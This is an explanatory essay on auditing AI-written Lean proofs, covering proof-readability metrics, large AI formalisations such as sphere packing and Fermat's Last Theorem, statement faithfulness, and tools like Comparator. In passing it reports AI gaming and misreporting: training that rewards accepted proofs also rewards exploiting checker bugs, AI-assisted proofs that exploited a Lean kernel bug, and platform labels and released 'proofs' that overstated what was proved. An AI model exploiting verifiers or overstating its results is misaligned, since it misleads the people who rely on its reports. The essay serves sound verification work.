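A declarative script states each intermediate claim and what it follows from, as a textbook does. Mizar, a Polish system that dates from 1973, works this way, and so does Isar, the proof language of the proof assistant Isabelle. The theorem `two_steps` could look like this in Isar:

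```
theorem two_steps:
  fixes a b c :: nat
  assumes hab: "a ≤ b" and hbc: "b ≤ c"
  shows "a ≤ c + 1"
proof -
  from hab hbc have "a ≤ c" by (rule le_trans)
  then show "a ≤ c + 1" by linarith
qed
```

A tactic script lists commands, and a claim appears only if the author chooses to state it. The Lean script with `hac` is nearly declarative, but these two lines would also do:

```
  apply Nat.le_succ_of_le
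  exact Nat.le_trans hab hbc
```

The first line changes the goal from *a* ≤ *c* + 1 to *a* ≤ *c*, but *a* ≤ *c* never appears in the text. A reader has to work it out or look at the proof state in an editor.

A proof term spells out every step, so in a long proof the few steps that contain an idea are hard to find among the routine ones.

Solver certificates leave the least for a person to read. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to settle a question about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*². They asked whether someone could colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The solver worked on a long list of true-or-false conditions. If `x3` means that 3 is red, the triple 3, 4, 5 contributes two of them:

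```
x3 or x4 or x5                   (not all blue)
not x3 or not x4 or not x5       (not all red)
```

The certificate that no colouring satisfies every condition took up about 200 terabytes. A person can read the conditions and the short program that generates them, but the certificate is too long for anyone to read. It also does not explain why there are no valid colourings from 7,825 onwards.

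An ordinary Lean proof can mix these formats, because calls to tactics like `omega` add certificates to the proof term. A fair comparison of authors has to separate what they wrote from what their tools added.

### OpenAI's library and mathlib

In October 2026, Aryal tried to compare AI-written formal proofs with human ones. The AI-written proofs came mainly from OpenAI's library of 524 projects, in which roughly 42% of the main results have Lean versions. The human proofs came mainly from mathlib, the largest shared library of mathematics in Lean. Mathlib is unusually polished because other contributors review each proof, and often have it shortened, before accepting it. Aryal therefore added human research projects, whose authors, like OpenAI's model, were trying to prove particular results.

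Aryal first measured how surprising the text of the proofs is to someone used to mathlib. A simple language model, trained on mathlib, predicted each token from the four before it. A token scores one bit of surprise if the model gave it a probability of one half, two bits if the probability was one quarter, and one more bit for each further halving.

The model needed 5.15 bits per token to encode parts of mathlib that it had not seen in training, compared with 7.00 for OpenAI's library and 6.67 for the human research code. These figures correspond to perplexities of about 36, 128 and 102, meaning that predicting each token was as hard as choosing among that many equally likely tokens. The comparison covered all 524 projects. Differences in subject matter don't explain the gap, because OpenAI's typical project was also harder to predict than mathlib's projects in the same area of mathematics.

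About three quarters of the gap between OpenAI and mathlib came from names. Mathlib builds its names from standard pieces, and an author who ignores the convention makes readers learn new vocabulary. But the measure doesn't show whether the new names are worse. In the human research projects, the parts that people wrote for later inclusion in mathlib scored 5.15 bits, the same as mathlib itself. The model evidently measures how closely a text follows mathlib's house style, which most human researchers don't follow closely either.

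Aryal compiled 96 randomly chosen OpenAI projects and examined the proof terms to see how the proofs work, regardless of how things in them are named. The sample contained about 36,000 theorems, the most a personal laptop could handle.

#### Claims that save no space

Aryal's next measure concerns intermediate claims like `hac`. Suppose a claim takes ten steps to prove and the proof uses it three times. Writing out the argument each time takes 30 steps. Proving it once and naming it takes 14: ten for the argument, one to introduce the name and three to use it. If the proof uses the claim only once, naming it takes 12 steps instead of ten.

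Aryal compared the size of every proof of at least ten steps with the size it would have if its author had named no claims. In OpenAI's library, 40% of these proofs were larger with their named claims than without them, compared with 26% in human research code and 13% in mathlib.

The extra claims, which Aryal describes as doing no work, don't make the proof shorter, but at least one of them, `hac`, is there to help the reader. In OpenAI's library, 82% of claims are used exactly once, but so are 74% in mathlib. Only about 2% and 1%, respectively, are never used and so help nobody.

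Most of the difference arises because OpenAI's model states claims more often. About 47% of its proofs contain at least one, compared with 17% in mathlib. Among proofs that contain any, the claims increase the size of about 85% of OpenAI's and about 76% of mathlib's. The increase is small. OpenAI's proofs are about 5% larger than they would be with only the claims that save space, and mathlib's are about 1% larger (converted from Aryal's averages, which are in bits).

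The 40% figure is therefore weak evidence that the proofs are hard to read. An auditor would need to know whether the claims mark the main stages of an argument or interrupt it with trivia. According to Aryal, the typical claim is a small equation that is proved with a single call to `omega` and used once, which sounds more like trivia.

#### Repetition

The last main measure, realised compression, shows how well authors avoid repeating themselves. Aryal expanded every proof until it had no named claims, searched the result for identical passages, and calculated how much space an author could save by proving each passage once and naming it. Realised compression is the share of this saving that the author's own claims achieve. An author who repeats the same ten-step argument three times without naming it has realised none of the saving.

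Authors realised 73% of the available saving in mathlib and 61% in human research code, while OpenAI's model realised 31%. Part of this gap comes from automated tools, which produce highly repetitive certificates in which an author can't name a passage. In proofs that call no automation, the figures rise to 86% for mathlib, 82% for human research code and 55% for OpenAI's model, so the two human groups are close but the model is still well behind.

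Repetition is better evidence of a difference in how AI systems organise proofs, because readers have to check whether a repeated argument really is the same each time. But most proofs contain little repetition. Naming repeated arguments so they can be reused would shrink proofs by an average of about 5% in OpenAI's library and under 1% in mathlib. It would halve the size of only about 1% of OpenAI's proofs.

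The measure also counts only exact repetition. Mathematicians usually remove repetition by finding a general lemma that covers several different cases, and Aryal's method can't detect when a proof lacks one. In 1984, the logician George Boolos gave an inference that takes a few pages to derive with lemmas, but whose derivation without them would not fit in the physical universe. Savings on that scale are rare in practice. Some mathlib proofs with hundreds of nested claims would be at least 2³⁰⁰ times as large without them, but in every collection Aryal measured, the claims that proof authors wrote could halve the size of at most 2.3% of proofs.

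#### What the controls removed

The table collects the main results.

| Measure | mathlib | Human research | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise per token | 5.15 bits | 6.67 bits | 7.00 bits |
| Steps in a typical theorem's proof | 18.5 | 29 | 27 |
| Intermediate claims per 100 steps | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.20 |
| Hypotheses that the proof never uses | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Proofs larger with their claims than without | 13% | 26% | 40% |
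| Realised compression | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| Realised compression, proofs without automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |

OpenAI's proofs are longer than mathlib's and leave more hypotheses unused, but neither trait is specific to AI, because human research proofs are just as long and leave at least as many hypotheses unused. Aryal attributes most of the extra length over mathlib to automation, which OpenAI's model uses in 21% of proofs, compared with 4% in mathlib. OpenAI's proofs differ from both mathlib and human research proofs in how many claims they make and how much they repeat.

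Automation also explains part of a broader difference in the mix of proof steps. Aryal removed the names and other particulars from every step, so that all uses of a rule such as "if *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* = *c*" looked alike, and compared how often each kind of step occurred. OpenAI's mix differed from mathlib's 5.8 times as much as a random sample of mathlib differs from the rest of the library. When Aryal counted each certificate as a single step, the figure fell to 3.7. For human research code, it fell from 1.8 to 1.1, which is within the range of chance. The test didn't control for subject matter, so some of the remaining difference may come from the topics OpenAI's model worked on.

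The main weakness is the human research sample, whose compiled part consists of 11 projects from only two efforts. Some theorems also failed to compile with the single version of mathlib that Aryal used, and long proofs failed more often than short ones.

Aryal also faced the problem of auditing AI-written code, because Anthropic's agent Claude Code had written all the software for the study. One check relied on the theorem in logic that removing a claim from a proof can create further claims to remove only if the removed claim has a certain form. The software reported exceptions in more than half of the relevant mathlib proofs. A theorem has no exceptions, so the software had to be wrong, and Aryal found two errors in it by printing out one of the supposed counterexamples.

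### A human and an AI version of the same argument

Aryal's figures summarise many proofs, and no reader took part in the study. Tan (2026), in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, examined a single AI-written proof closely. The conjecture concerns lists of *n* whole numbers that add up to zero. Without any help from AI, Tan wrote a Lean library that disproves it whenever *n* is at least 5. The case *n* = 4 was open until September 2026, when a programmer published a Lean disproof written mostly by GPT-6 Astra. Tan then rewrote this disproof by hand to fit the library.

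The AI version gives names to the parts of a formula. Three of them are:

```
def a (u : ℤ) : ℤ := u
def b (u : ℤ) : ℤ := u - 8
def ell (u : ℤ) : ℤ := 2 * u - 3
```

`ℤ` stands for the whole numbers, including negative ones. The name `a` is just another name for `u`. Tan objects that names like this save almost no space, and that some tactics can't use them until the author tells Lean to replace them with what they stand for. Babbage warned against this kind of symbol. In Tan's version, only one long polynomial has a name.

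Tan also thinks that authors should choose the tactic that best describes the step. A reader can translate most tactics into the stock phrases of a written proof. `have` means "we first prove", `suffices` means "it is enough to prove", and `rw`, short for rewrite, means "we can rewrite this as". Tan replaced the first of these lines with the second:

```
AI      have hq' : q < (9 / 8 : ℝ) := EReal.coe_lt_coe_iff.mp hq
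Tan     rw [EReal.coe_lt_coe_iff] at hq
```

Both lines convert a fact called `hq` from one number system to another. The AI version presents the result as a new claim, although it adds no information, and uses it once. Tan's line shows that only the form changes. However, the AI version also states that *q* is less than 9/8, which a reader of Tan's line has to look up in a code editor. Someone reading on paper could reasonably prefer the AI version, so it is hard to call either line more readable without knowing how people will read it.

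Tan calls careless AI formalisations "write-only" and chose examples to support a case for writing Lean by hand. But Tan also understood this proof well enough to rebuild it within six weeks of its publication, and found its construction broadly similar to the ones already in the library. The AI version was harder to read than necessary, but a human could still understand it.

### Using automation to make proofs readable

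Heavy use of automation need not make a proof obscure. Macbeth (2025), in *Proofs and the tools they use*, recommended a style that depends on it. One example was a competition problem from 1990, which asks for the positive number *x* that satisfies this equation:

```
1/(x² − 10x − 29) + 1/(x² − 10x − 45) = 2/(x² − 10x − 69)
```

Macbeth's proof has two main steps. It clears the denominators, then calls a standard algorithm for polynomial equations, which shows that (*x* − 13)(*x* + 3) = 0. Since *x* is positive, it must be 13. The algebra in between is tedious, but a reader who knows what the algorithm can do doesn't need to see it.

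Proofs in this style have few steps, each a call to a standard algorithm with a precise scope. Macbeth describes the style as "hard to write but easy to read". The algorithms do the calculations, and the reader can still see the plan of the proof. In the proof of `two_steps` with `omega`, by contrast, a single call contains the entire argument.

Macbeth had seen few AI-written proofs like this. In the examples from published research, much of the text was irrelevant, because the models didn't make full use of their tactics. Macbeth suggested several reasons. Some of the tactics were fairly new, and people rarely write in this style, so models had few examples to learn from. One useful tactic, `polyrith`, replaces itself with its output, so its name doesn't appear in the finished proofs that models train on. Developers had also rewarded the models only for producing a proof, however clumsy.

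The talk dates from April 2025, and the systems it criticised are long obsolete, but Aryal's later results suggest that the habit may have lasted. The pattern that most distinguished OpenAI's library was a call to `omega` in the middle of a chain of equations. It was unusually prominent in 6.3% of OpenAI's theorems, 0.7% of mathlib's and 0.5% of those in human research code. Calling automation for one small fact after another is quite different from what Macbeth recommends. But Aryal didn't look for Macbeth's style, so current models may use it more often than these figures suggest.

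### The sphere-packing proof

Individual steps matter less when a proof is tens of thousands of lines long. The best-documented example is the formalisation of Maryna Viazovska's 2016 proof of the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight-dimensional space. Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then a student, began formalising the proof in Lean in 2024. They wrote a blueprint, a detailed plan that divides a proof into small pieces, and volunteers worked on the pieces.

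In February 2026 Gauss, an AI system from the company Math, Inc., completed the formal proof for sphere packing in 8 dimensions in five days. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* that the project grew from about 20,000 lines to 80,000, and that later compression reduced it to 60,000. Other accounts give larger numbers because they include Gauss's proof of a second theorem, for 24 dimensions, which Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* puts at around 120,000 lines. The mathematician David Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, counts 200,000 lines for the two proofs together.

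The theorem itself takes up one statement:

```
theorem SpherePacking.MainTheorem :
    SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density
```

The theorem is that no sphere packing in eight dimensions is denser than an arrangement called E8, which fills about 25% of the space. People had written the definitions behind this statement before Gauss started, and the main ones fit on a page or two. An auditor can read those pages to learn what the 60,000 lines prove, but would do better to read Viazovska's paper to understand why it is true.

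An unreadable proof most affects the people who hoped to build on it. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) calls the formalisation of Viazovska's work "close to worthless" on its own, because nobody had doubted that she was right. The volunteers wanted to understand her work better and to produce Lean code that other projects could use.

Gauss's code was poorly suited to this. Hariharan and colleagues found many small definitions that a person would have written directly into the proofs, and repeated patterns that a person would have extracted into a lemma. Some proofs ran to hundreds of lines. Others established trivial facts, such as 4 = 2 + 2, or special cases of theorems already in mathlib. The team found that generating the proof had been easier than cleaning it up. By April 2026 they still didn't know exactly how closely it followed the argument they had planned. Even at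 ten seconds a line, reading the proof once would take a person about four weeks of full-time work.

Aryal's measurements of Gauss's sphere-packing code fit this description. The code realised only 14% of the available compression, or 33% in proofs without automation, which was the lowest of any collection in the study. Yet its mix of steps was closer to human proofs than that of any other AI-written collection. The individual steps look fairly ordinary, but the code lacks organisation, which readers need more as a proof gets longer.

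### Proofs that nobody understands

Bessis uses the sphere-packing proof to argue that mathematics can gain verified theorems without gaining much knowledge. In the past, proving a hard theorem usually required inventing new concepts, so the theorem was good evidence that somebody had understood something new. Mathematicians therefore rewarded theorems, although they often valued the concepts more. Bessis considers two definitions his best work, but he made his name by using one of them to settle a well-known conjecture. Other researchers later built on his concepts in a 700-page book.

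AI systems can prove theorems without producing concepts that people can use. Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into two layers: mathlib, which people understand, and "Mathslop", a collection of results that are certainly true but whose proofs no human has ever understood. Moving a proof from Mathslop to mathlib requires turning a one-off formalisation into general, reusable library code, which the mathematician Alex Kontorovich calls canonisation. This can change the definitions and even the theorem. In spring 2026, Bessis judged that AI systems had almost no ability to do it.

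He also doubts that people will tidy up for them, because Math, Inc. has already received the credit for the first formalisation and mathematicians get little reward for such work. He quotes Patrick Massot, an expert on formal proofs, who fears that AI companies will turn the field into a "giant radioactive wasteland" and advises young people to choose less prominent projects.

Some evidence is more encouraging. Avigad reports that Math, Inc. agreed to share the credit and help improve the code. Hariharan and colleagues were bringing it up to mathlib's standards in April, and Tan rewrote the four-number disproof without gaining priority or fame. But these people had strong reasons to care about the particular theorems, so volunteers are much less likely to do the same for 26 million lines from OpenAI.

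Bessis accepts that an unreadable proof can still be valuable. If a theorem about plasma would help engineers build a fusion reactor, he thinks it would be rational to use the result and wait a century for an explanation. A reader of *The fall of the theorem economy*, a LessWrong post sharing Bessis's essay, replied that merely knowing something is provable can help people find a more enlightening proof. The sphere-packing formalisation couldn't help in this way, because mathematicians already had a proof they understood. The four-number case is a better example, because nobody knew the answer until GPT-6 Astra's disproof appeared, and Tan's more readable version came afterwards.

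## Checking the statement instead of reading the proof or program

In July 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard took less than five minutes to accept an AI-written theorem about group schemes, which are objects in algebraic geometry. The theorem settled a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. OpenAI's model Sol had found a counterexample, and Anthropic's model Fable had turned the argument into 1,076 lines of Lean. Buzzard, who works at Imperial College London and helps to maintain mathlib, describes the audit in a post on his blog, Xena, called *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. He scanned the file for commands that might damage his computer, then compiled it. He also read the theorem's statement that a counterexample exists, which used only concepts defined in mathlib, but he didn't need to follow the proof.

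*ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026), a scheme for grading Lean proofs, uses the term "statement closure" for the part that an auditor still has to read. It stops at definitions that experts have already vetted, such as those in mathlib.

A proof can use odd lemmas and still prove a sensible statement. One of Mickus and Petkevičius's examples is the lemma that log(*x*/*x*) = 0 for every real number *x*, including 0. Mathematicians leave 0/0 and log 0 undefined, but Lean's functions must return a value for every input, and mathlib sets both to 0.

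### What the reader still has to trust

An auditor who skips the proof relies on the kernel, the axioms, the definitions, and the match between the formal statement and the claim that somebody meant to prove. Lean's tools mostly test the first two. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* arranges the tests from weakest to strongest:

| Test | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Blue ticks beside the theorem in the editor | Catches errors and gaps in the theorem's own proof |
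| List of axioms | Catches gaps in earlier results, and extra assumptions |
| Replaying the stored proofs through the kernel | Catches theorems that some code added without sending them to the kernel |
| Comparator, a separate checking tool | Catches altered definitions, malicious code, and bugs that affect only some checkers |

Lean's logic has three standard axioms. The command `sorry` lets an author leave a gap in a proof, and Lean records the gap as an extra axiom. The ticks can therefore appear beside a theorem that depends on unproved lemmas, but the list of axioms reveals the gap. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows the ticks beside a nonsensical proof that exploited a bug outside the kernel. The list of axioms revealed that problem too.

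*Validating a Lean Proof* recommends Comparator for any proof that might be malicious, and it treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This precaution makes sense even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, because training that rewards a model for every accepted proof also rewards it for finding bugs in the checker.

The kernel can have bugs as well. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The disproof, produced with help from AI, exploited a bug in the kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour, according to their account as quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

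Comparator would not have stopped an attacker who knew about this bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) adds that nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, didn't share it. But nanoda had recently had a different bug, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both bugs. Adding checkers protects well against accidents, but less well against an author who can look for a weakness in each one. Lean now also comes with two formally verified checkers.

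### True theorems that prove too little

No kernel can detect a statement that doesn't mean what its author intended. Buzzard gives a simple case in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). With the letters changed, it reads:

```
def FermatAttempt : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's `ℕ` includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The definition compiles, but the statement is false, so anyone who tries to prove it will fail and may discover the mistake.

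A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because the mistake makes it easier to prove. Suppose that somebody tries to improve this version by putting the three numbers in order, and gets the last comparison backwards:

```
theorem fermat_ordered (x y z n : ℕ) (hn : n ≥ 3)
    (hxy : x < y) (hyz : y < z) (hzx : z < x) :
    x^n + y^n ≠ z^n := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

Each hypothesis looks reasonable, but together they require *x* to be less than itself. The command `exfalso` replaces the conclusion with `False`, so the proof needs only a contradiction among the hypotheses, which `omega` finds. The kernel is right to accept the proof, since there can be no counterexample when no numbers satisfy the hypotheses, but this also means the theorem applies to no numbers. The same two commands would still work if the author changed `≠` to `=` in the conclusion.

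*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a tool that automates this test. It replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and compiles the proof again. If it still compiles, the hypotheses probably contradict each other. A formula about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, which are functions used in optics, prompted the tool. The formula's formal statement had passed a check for faithfulness that translated it back into ordinary language. A review of the proof then showed that two of the hypotheses, about the order and completeness of the list of zeros, could not both hold.

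That case shows a limit of reading only the statement, because the evidence that the statement was wrong was in the proof. If the proof of a hard theorem is surprisingly short or never uses the goal, that is a good reason to reread the hypotheses. An author can also show that the hypotheses don't contradict each other by giving an example that satisfies all of them.

Other statements are narrower than they should be. Mickus and Petkevičius use the inequality √(*ab*) ≤ (*a* + *b*)/2, which holds for all non-negative *a* and *b*. A version that requires both numbers to be at least 1 is true and compiles, but it leaves out every pair in which either number is less than 1.

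They also watched an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, run into a trap in Lean's notation while it worked on an open problem. The expression was:

```
(12 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 7)
```

A mathematician would read 12^(1/7) as the seventh root of 12, about 1.43, but Lean gives it the value 1. Unless the author specifies otherwise, Lean treats the exponent as a whole number, and whole-number division rounds 1/7 down to 0. Closeness of mapping, the resemblance between a notation and what it describes, usually helps readers. Here it hides the error, because the Lean expression looks the same as the intended mathematics.

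### What audits of AI-written proofs have found

Several audits in 2026 found few faults in AI-written proofs but many in the statements being proved. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu examined the published output of three AI provers on miniF2F, a collection of competition problems stated in Lean. Their four checks listed each proof's axioms, searched for banned tactics, tested the negation of each statement for counterexamples, and scored how well the formal statement matched the problem in words.

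Yang and colleagues checked 438 proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 by Kimina-Prover-72B and found no gaps. Eleven of the Kimina proofs used `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code, so anyone who accepts them has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

The statements did less well, with the automatic score classing 15.2% of DeepSeek's items in the main test set as mismatched with the original problems. That is within 1.2 percentage points of the rate experts found in other work. Since miniF2F supplies the formal statements, these faults are in the benchmark, not in the prover's answers. The score may also get the overall rate right but misclassify particular problems.

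The third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, had no published proofs to audit. The files released as its proofs were the benchmark's own questions, with `sorry` in place of the proofs. This was a failure of publication and is weak evidence about the prover. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) generated new proofs with a small version of the same system and found no hidden gaps in the successful ones.

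In OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics, 290 theorems come with Lean code. Buzzard reports on Xena that for about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the conjecture.

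Labels such as "proved" can mislead in the same way. Mickus and Petkevičius audited ten linked projects seeking faster ways to multiply large whole numbers on Prove2Me, a platform where people and AI agents formalise mathematics together. The platform marked 88% of the entries as proved, but only three of the ten projects had established their full claims. Two others had proved special cases with fixed numbers, and five were unfinished. In the session with DeepSeek, the model proved 21 theorems that the platform accepted, but none made progress towards the target theorem. Two used the wrong data layout because the model had misunderstood what the number 1,152 referred to. Only one person did the grading, so another auditor might grade some of the work differently.

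Models can help compare a formal statement with its source, but different models make different kinds of mistakes. Mickus and Petkevičius cite tests of LeanTrail, a tool that matches papers to Lean code. Of the claims that Gemini 3.8 Flash marked as formalised, 17.9% had only a weaker Lean version. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it recognised only 52.4% of the claims that had been formalised. An auditor would probably prefer GPT-6 Sol's errors, since they lead to extra reading instead of false confidence.

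Better models will reduce these errors, but no program can eliminate them. Mickus and Petkevičius also cite a proof by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a translation into formal language preserves the meaning. Google DeepMind's experimental site *Formal Papers* displays claims from research papers beside their Lean versions, with a warning that a person still has to verify the match.

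### The Lean community's standards

In December 2025, Rute (2025) started a discussion on the Lean community's forum, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, about what to require of someone who claims to have solved an open problem. Amateurs, professional mathematicians and AI companies were beginning to offer Lean files as evidence, but there was no agreement on what made such a file convincing. Rute wanted clear guidance, an agreed way to specify the theorem that a proof must establish, and thorough testing of Comparator, which was then at an early stage.

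Other participants doubted that this would be enough. Buzzard expected the people most in need of guidance to ignore it and believe a flattering chatbot instead. Timothy Chow pointed out that a famous conjecture is the easy case, because experts can agree on its formal statement in advance. A referee would find it much harder to confirm that a Lean theorem matches an obscure lemma in a new paper. Boris Alexeev thought that wrongly formalised statements were the biggest problem among people acting in good faith.

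Niels Voss identified a cause in the notation itself. A Lean file mixes text that a reader must trust, such as definitions and statements, with proofs that the kernel will check. Code in the untrusted part can affect the trusted part, for example by changing what `+` means. Comparator separates them. Someone trustworthy writes a short challenge file, and the prover submits a solution:

```
Challenge                        Solution

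import Mathlib                   import Mathlib
theorem main :                   theorem main :
    FermatLastTheorem := by          FermatLastTheorem := by
  sorry                            (the proof)
```

Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious code can do little harm, and exports the proof as plain data. It checks that the challenge and solution files state exactly the same theorem, including every definition it depends on. It also checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms and that the chosen kernels accept it. The auditor then has to read only the challenge file and whatever it imports.

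By late 2026 Comparator came with Lean. The Lean community's guidelines, *Did you prove it?*, require a complete project that other people can compile. If mathlib doesn't already contain the statement, a Lean expert also has to confirm that it matches the claim. In February the mathematician Terence Tao similarly warned that a Lean certificate can be worthless if it adds axioms or if the statement contains a subtle error. He thought the risk of such an error was greatest when an AI wrote the statement too.

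In a November post, Buzzard reduced the requirements to four: a correct statement, code that compiles, confirmation that the code proves that statement, and a proof that passes independent checks. Eight days later, the community applied them to an enormous proof.

### Proofs that are too long to read

Three proofs from 2026 show how little of a formal proof an auditor may need to read. The Grothendieck counterexample is included for comparison.

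| Theorem | What a person needs to read | Total length of the Lean code | Who has checked the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grothendieck counterexample | The statement | 1,076 lines | Buzzard |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | One line | 13 million lines | mathlib's maintainers |
| Riemann hypothesis | A few lines | 17 million lines | Experts in Lean and number theory |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Five lines, and about 5,600 lines of definitions | 43.1 million lines | Nobody, as far as Buzzard knows |

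#### Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in August. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote and proved 29,511 intermediate theorems. They usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, and this caught several false ones. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* adds that the tool Comparator matched the final statement to the one in mathlib. The proof uses only the three standard axioms, and the proof checker nanoda accepted it.

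Buzzard, who had led a community effort to formalise the same theorem, also checked the code. His computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile it, and he told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled. An auditor can therefore skip reading the 13 million lines but may need expensive hardware to compile them.

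This audit covers only the final theorem. The agents proved several famous results along the way, including Mazur's theorem about elliptic curves, but only in the special cases that Fermat's theorem required. Someone who wants to reuse one of those results has to read its statement and definitions separately.

#### The finite simple groups

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry. Their classification is the theorem that each one belongs to a known infinite family or is one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents, which formalised the proof in 24 days. The work uncovered 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, all of which the team had to resolve.

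The statement is short because it delegates most of its content to definitions. An early Lean version by van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, which left out the proof, had the same general form:

```
If G is a finite simple group, then
    G is cyclic of prime order, or
    G is alternating, or
    G is of Lie type, or
    G is sporadic.
```

A reader needs exact definitions of all 26 sporadic groups to understand the last line, and mathlib lacks most of them. Axiom's statement takes them from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. At ten seconds a line, a person could read the 5,600 lines of relevant definitions in about two working days, though a specialist would surely need longer to check them properly. Reading the whole proof at the same speed would take about 60 working years. Yet Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic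 groups.

He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the real sporadic group would be missing from the list and would be a counterexample, so nobody could prove the theorem. But this argument doesn't rule out mistakes that make the theorem weaker and easier to prove, such as a definition that includes groups that don't belong on the list, or a definition of "simple" that excludes some simple groups. An auditor could test for such mistakes by proving known facts from the definitions, for instance that the Monster, the largest sporadic group, has the right number of elements.

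Some statements are longer still. Stating the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines beyond mathlib in one proposed Lean version.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed with Claude. In this case mathlib already had the statement. With names added to its hypotheses, it reads:

```
∀ (s : ℂ) (isZero : riemannZeta s = 0)
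  (nontrivial : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))
  (notOne : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number *s*, and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is a half. The last hypothesis excludes 1, where mathematicians leave the function undefined but Lean's version must return a value. The `1 / 2` means a half because Lean is comparing it with a real number. In an exponent, `1 / 2` would usually mean 0.

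The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared the proof correct a day after its release and explained how it met Buzzard's four criteria. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two tools had confirmed that the theorem was the one stated in mathlib. Several independent checkers had accepted the proof, including two whose developers had proved, relative to set theory, that the checkers cannot accept a false proof.

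*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the data so that others can repeat the tests. The fastest check took less than four minutes on a powerful computer. The challenge file held the theorem's statement and four related ones, which together brought in 51,692 declarations from Lean and mathlib. Nobody reread all of those for the audit. Reading a statement of a few lines is enough only because people had already spent years reviewing the library it depends on.

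### When the display misleads

Reading the statement helps only if the text on the screen matches what the kernel checked. Robert Pollack's *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998) separates the question of whether a proof is valid from the question of what it proves. A small program can check validity, but a person has to read the statement to know what was proved, and usually reads a version that the proof assistant has formatted for display.

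That version can be misleading. *Did you prove it?* warns that an author can redefine Lean's basic symbols, as in this example:

```
local infixl:65 (priority := high) " + " => Nat.mul

theorem surprising : 2 + 3 = 6 := rfl
```

The first line makes `+` stand for multiplication. The kernel then correctly checks that 2 times 3 is 6. Someone who sees only the theorem would read it as a false statement that Lean has accepted. In a long file, the line that changes the meaning could be thousands of lines from the theorem.

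Freek Wiedijk, another computer scientist, turned Pollack's concern into a test in *Pollack-Inconsistency* (2012). A proof assistant passes if it can read back any formula it prints and get the same formula. He found that many proof assistants failed, and argued that a small change to their printing code would fix this. In the example above, Lean would pass if it read the formula back in the same file, because `+` would still mean multiplication. In a new file with standard notation, the printed formula would be false. A trusted challenge file protects the reader in much the same way, because whoever writes the proof can't change the notation in that file.

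Displays can also fail by accident. Dillies and Grechuk (2025) discussed a past bug that could make Lean silently discard a faulty theorem, while the panel that shows the state of a proof gave no sign of a problem.

Notation for an audit therefore needs faithful display, meaning that what the reader sees should determine what the machine checks. None of Green's dimensions quite covers this, though hidden dependencies and error-proneness come close. Faithful display can conflict with readability. *Validating a Lean Proof* points out that some external checkers can print a statement in a raw form that ignores custom notation. But `Eq (Nat.mul 2 3) 6` is harder to read than `2 * 3 = 6`, and the difference grows quickly with longer statements. An editor can also display source code in a way that suggests a different meaning from the one the compiler gives it.

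### Specifications for programs

A program can also have a formal statement, called a specification. For a single function, this is often a contract, which lists what must be true when the function starts and what will then be true when it finishes. A proof shows that the code satisfies the contract for every permitted input.

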